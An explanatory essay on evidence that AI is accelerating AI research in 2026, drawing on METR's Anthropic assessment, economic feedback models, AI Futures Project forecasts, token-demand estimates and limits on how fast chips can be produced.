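The best evidence for this position comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked there from August to October 2026 with access to staff, compute data and the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a capability index, progress since October 2025 ran at 1.9 times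 the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration in AI progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with much uncertainty. It also saw no clear sign that a lack of chips, data or ideas would stop further progress within twelve months, but it wasn't confident about this.

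Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the pace of AI progress has doubled while compute grows no faster than before, labs must be finding better methods perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because those methods have to supply all the extra progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, widens this range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, progress grows only with the square root of labour, so researchers must be 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra's rough estimate rises to 10 because ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated those informal polls as very weak evidence.

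Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

How much of the acceleration AI caused is also disputed. Training is only part of a lab's compute use, and Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. By the formula above, if labour and research compute grew by the same factor, compute would account for 45% of the extra progress. Tadepalli estimates that counting research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

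Anthropic's stock of chips was also growing quickly throughout this period. METR found that progress accelerated without faster growth in training compute, but this does not show that progress would continue without any growth in compute.

Cunningham and colleagues asked when it could. Their test is whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. In their basic model, that happens when:

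(effect of past progress on new discoveries) + (effect of capability on new discoveries) × (effect of better methods on capability) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. The first effect is normally well below 1, because easy discoveries come first. Multiplying the two effects gives the feedback from AI to AI research. Using Epoch AI's capability index, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each extra point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, compared with the 4-fold gain the model requires.

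This result is from September 2026, before METR's report, and Cunningham and colleagues thought the feedback was getting stronger. The calculation also relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. So it is evidence that progress was not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026, but only weak evidence about 2027.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways better AI can help research on the same chips. Greater efficiency lets each chip do more research work, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model deliberately leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it can show whether AI can replace researchers but not whether chips would then limit research.

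### The AI Futures Project's forecast

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little change in the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. METR's report then led the group to bring its forecasts forward sharply. Hardware enters the group's model directly, because the model estimates how much effective compute a lab needs before AI can automate coding. Even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

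Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that METR's estimates imply just that. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. They mean a system good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human team with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods gave these dates for the superhuman researcher:

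| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Steady improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's contribution per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

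Several of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or its employees' reports, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Other close observers are more cautious. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more broadly to the many forecasts that extrapolate the length of task AI can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, the length of task in OpenAI's data grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. These data don't contradict METR's finding, which is about well-specified tasks, but they are a good reason to doubt that progress on those tasks carries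 over to all of research.

### The case that organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. For example, if AI finds promising drugs faster, patients still have to wait years for clinical trials. Regulators could shorten that wait by rethinking how they test drugs, but faster chips wouldn't shorten it. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" in this sense.

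This position is mainly about effects, so it is compatible with either view of what drives capability. But it also includes a claim about AI research itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They call these first results and plan to repeat the test with better models.

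Adoption also affects hardware, because if customers are slow to find uses for AI, labs earn less and can order fewer chips. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled between January and August 2026, so slow adoption isn't limiting chip purchases at present, though it may well limit AI's benefits in medicine or law.

### Is demand for tokens outgrowing capacity?

Serving customers takes chips that could otherwise be used for research. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world could produce and compared the result with demand. It assumed that all 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, and that each user received at least 35 tokens per second.

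The calculation compares the time a rack needs for arithmetic with the time it needs to move data, and takes the longer. For B users at once, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, a GB200 rack needs:

time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

As in the earlier H100 example, adding users raises total output only until arithmetic speed becomes the limit, which happens here at about 870 users. Epoch AI then lowered the estimate of a rack's output from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000 to match 111 real test runs.

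It put demand at current prices between 0.2 and 4 billion output tokens per second. The estimate extends heavy use at companies such as Meta and Apple to software engineers worldwide. The number of tokens that Google processes, and an outside estimate for all providers, have both grown about 10-fold a year, while Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold. If those rates continue and both estimates describe the same date, demand overtakes supply after:

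| Prompt length (tokens) | Supply (billion output tokens per second) | If demand starts at 4 billion | If demand starts at 0.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 | 1.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 | 6 | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 | 0.5 | already | 10 months |

The Blackwell chips in the calculation made up only about 40% of the world's computing capacity. If the rest were equally good at this work, each date would be about ten months later. The more important weakness is that nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing these tokens are, and small models need far fewer chips than large ones for the same growth in tokens. Still, even the 4.6-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's newer inference index is less than half the growth in tokens. Anthropic has already reduced users' quotas at busy times and rents on old chips are rising, which also suggest that computing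 capacity is short.

The effect on research depends on how fast the computing needed per token falls. Suppose a lab starts with half its compute on research and half on serving, as OpenAI did in 2025, and its total capacity grows 4-fold in a year. If users want 10 times as many tokens and each token takes as much computing as before, serving would need 125% of the lab's capacity. The lab would have to raise prices, ration use or move customers to smaller models to keep any research going. If demand grows by the same amount but the lab cuts the computing per token to a third, serving would need only 42% of capacity, and research would get a larger share than before.

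A chip shortage makes research more expensive for an AI lab, because every chip used for an experiment could be serving paying customers. But customers also pay higher prices during a shortage, which helps the lab buy more chips, and competition gives it a strong reason to keep up in research. So a moderate shortage would probably hurt ordinary users before it slowed work on frontier models.

AI research now uses a lot of tokens. According to Inc. Russia's account of the UK institute's letter, the average OpenAI researcher directs AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from half a day at the start of 2026. At OpenAI's public prices, those agents cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding stock. As AI does more of the research, a lab's progress depends more on how fast its chips run models, and this speed is what new chip generations improve most.

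### Can AI speed up the chips?

If AI could design better chips quickly, slow hardware would be a temporary problem. There is some evidence that AI improves designs. For example, Amazon's AI agents made a Trainium4 circuit 30% more energy-efficient. But this is a gain in circuit quality, and we can infer little from it about how much sooner the chip will ship.

Shortening the design stage would only partly speed up new chips, because much of the schedule comes afterwards. Rubin was at the factory in August 2025, and complete racks shipped a year later. If a chip needs two years of design followed by a year like Rubin's, using AI to halve the design time would cut the total from three years to two, and even instant design would leave a year. AI might also shorten the testing and software work in that year, but processing the wafers and packaging the chips takes months however good the design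 is.

Factories are even slower to expand. SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in July 2026 by listing its shares in New York, so it has plenty of money to build more. But Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reports that the chairman of its parent group expects demand for memory to exceed supply by about 20% through 2030, even with new factories. He benefits if investors believe demand will last, but his timescale is consistent with the years it takes to introduce a manufacturing process or build a large data centre.

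A chip that AI designed today would therefore reach customers in quantity around the end of 2027 at the earliest. If the AI Futures Project is right, the first superhuman AI researchers will already exist by then, and they will have to run on Blackwell, Rubin and whatever version of Rubin Ultra Nvidia ships. Feynman and later chips would affect how fast progress continues after that. If automating AI research takes longer, they will also affect when it happens.
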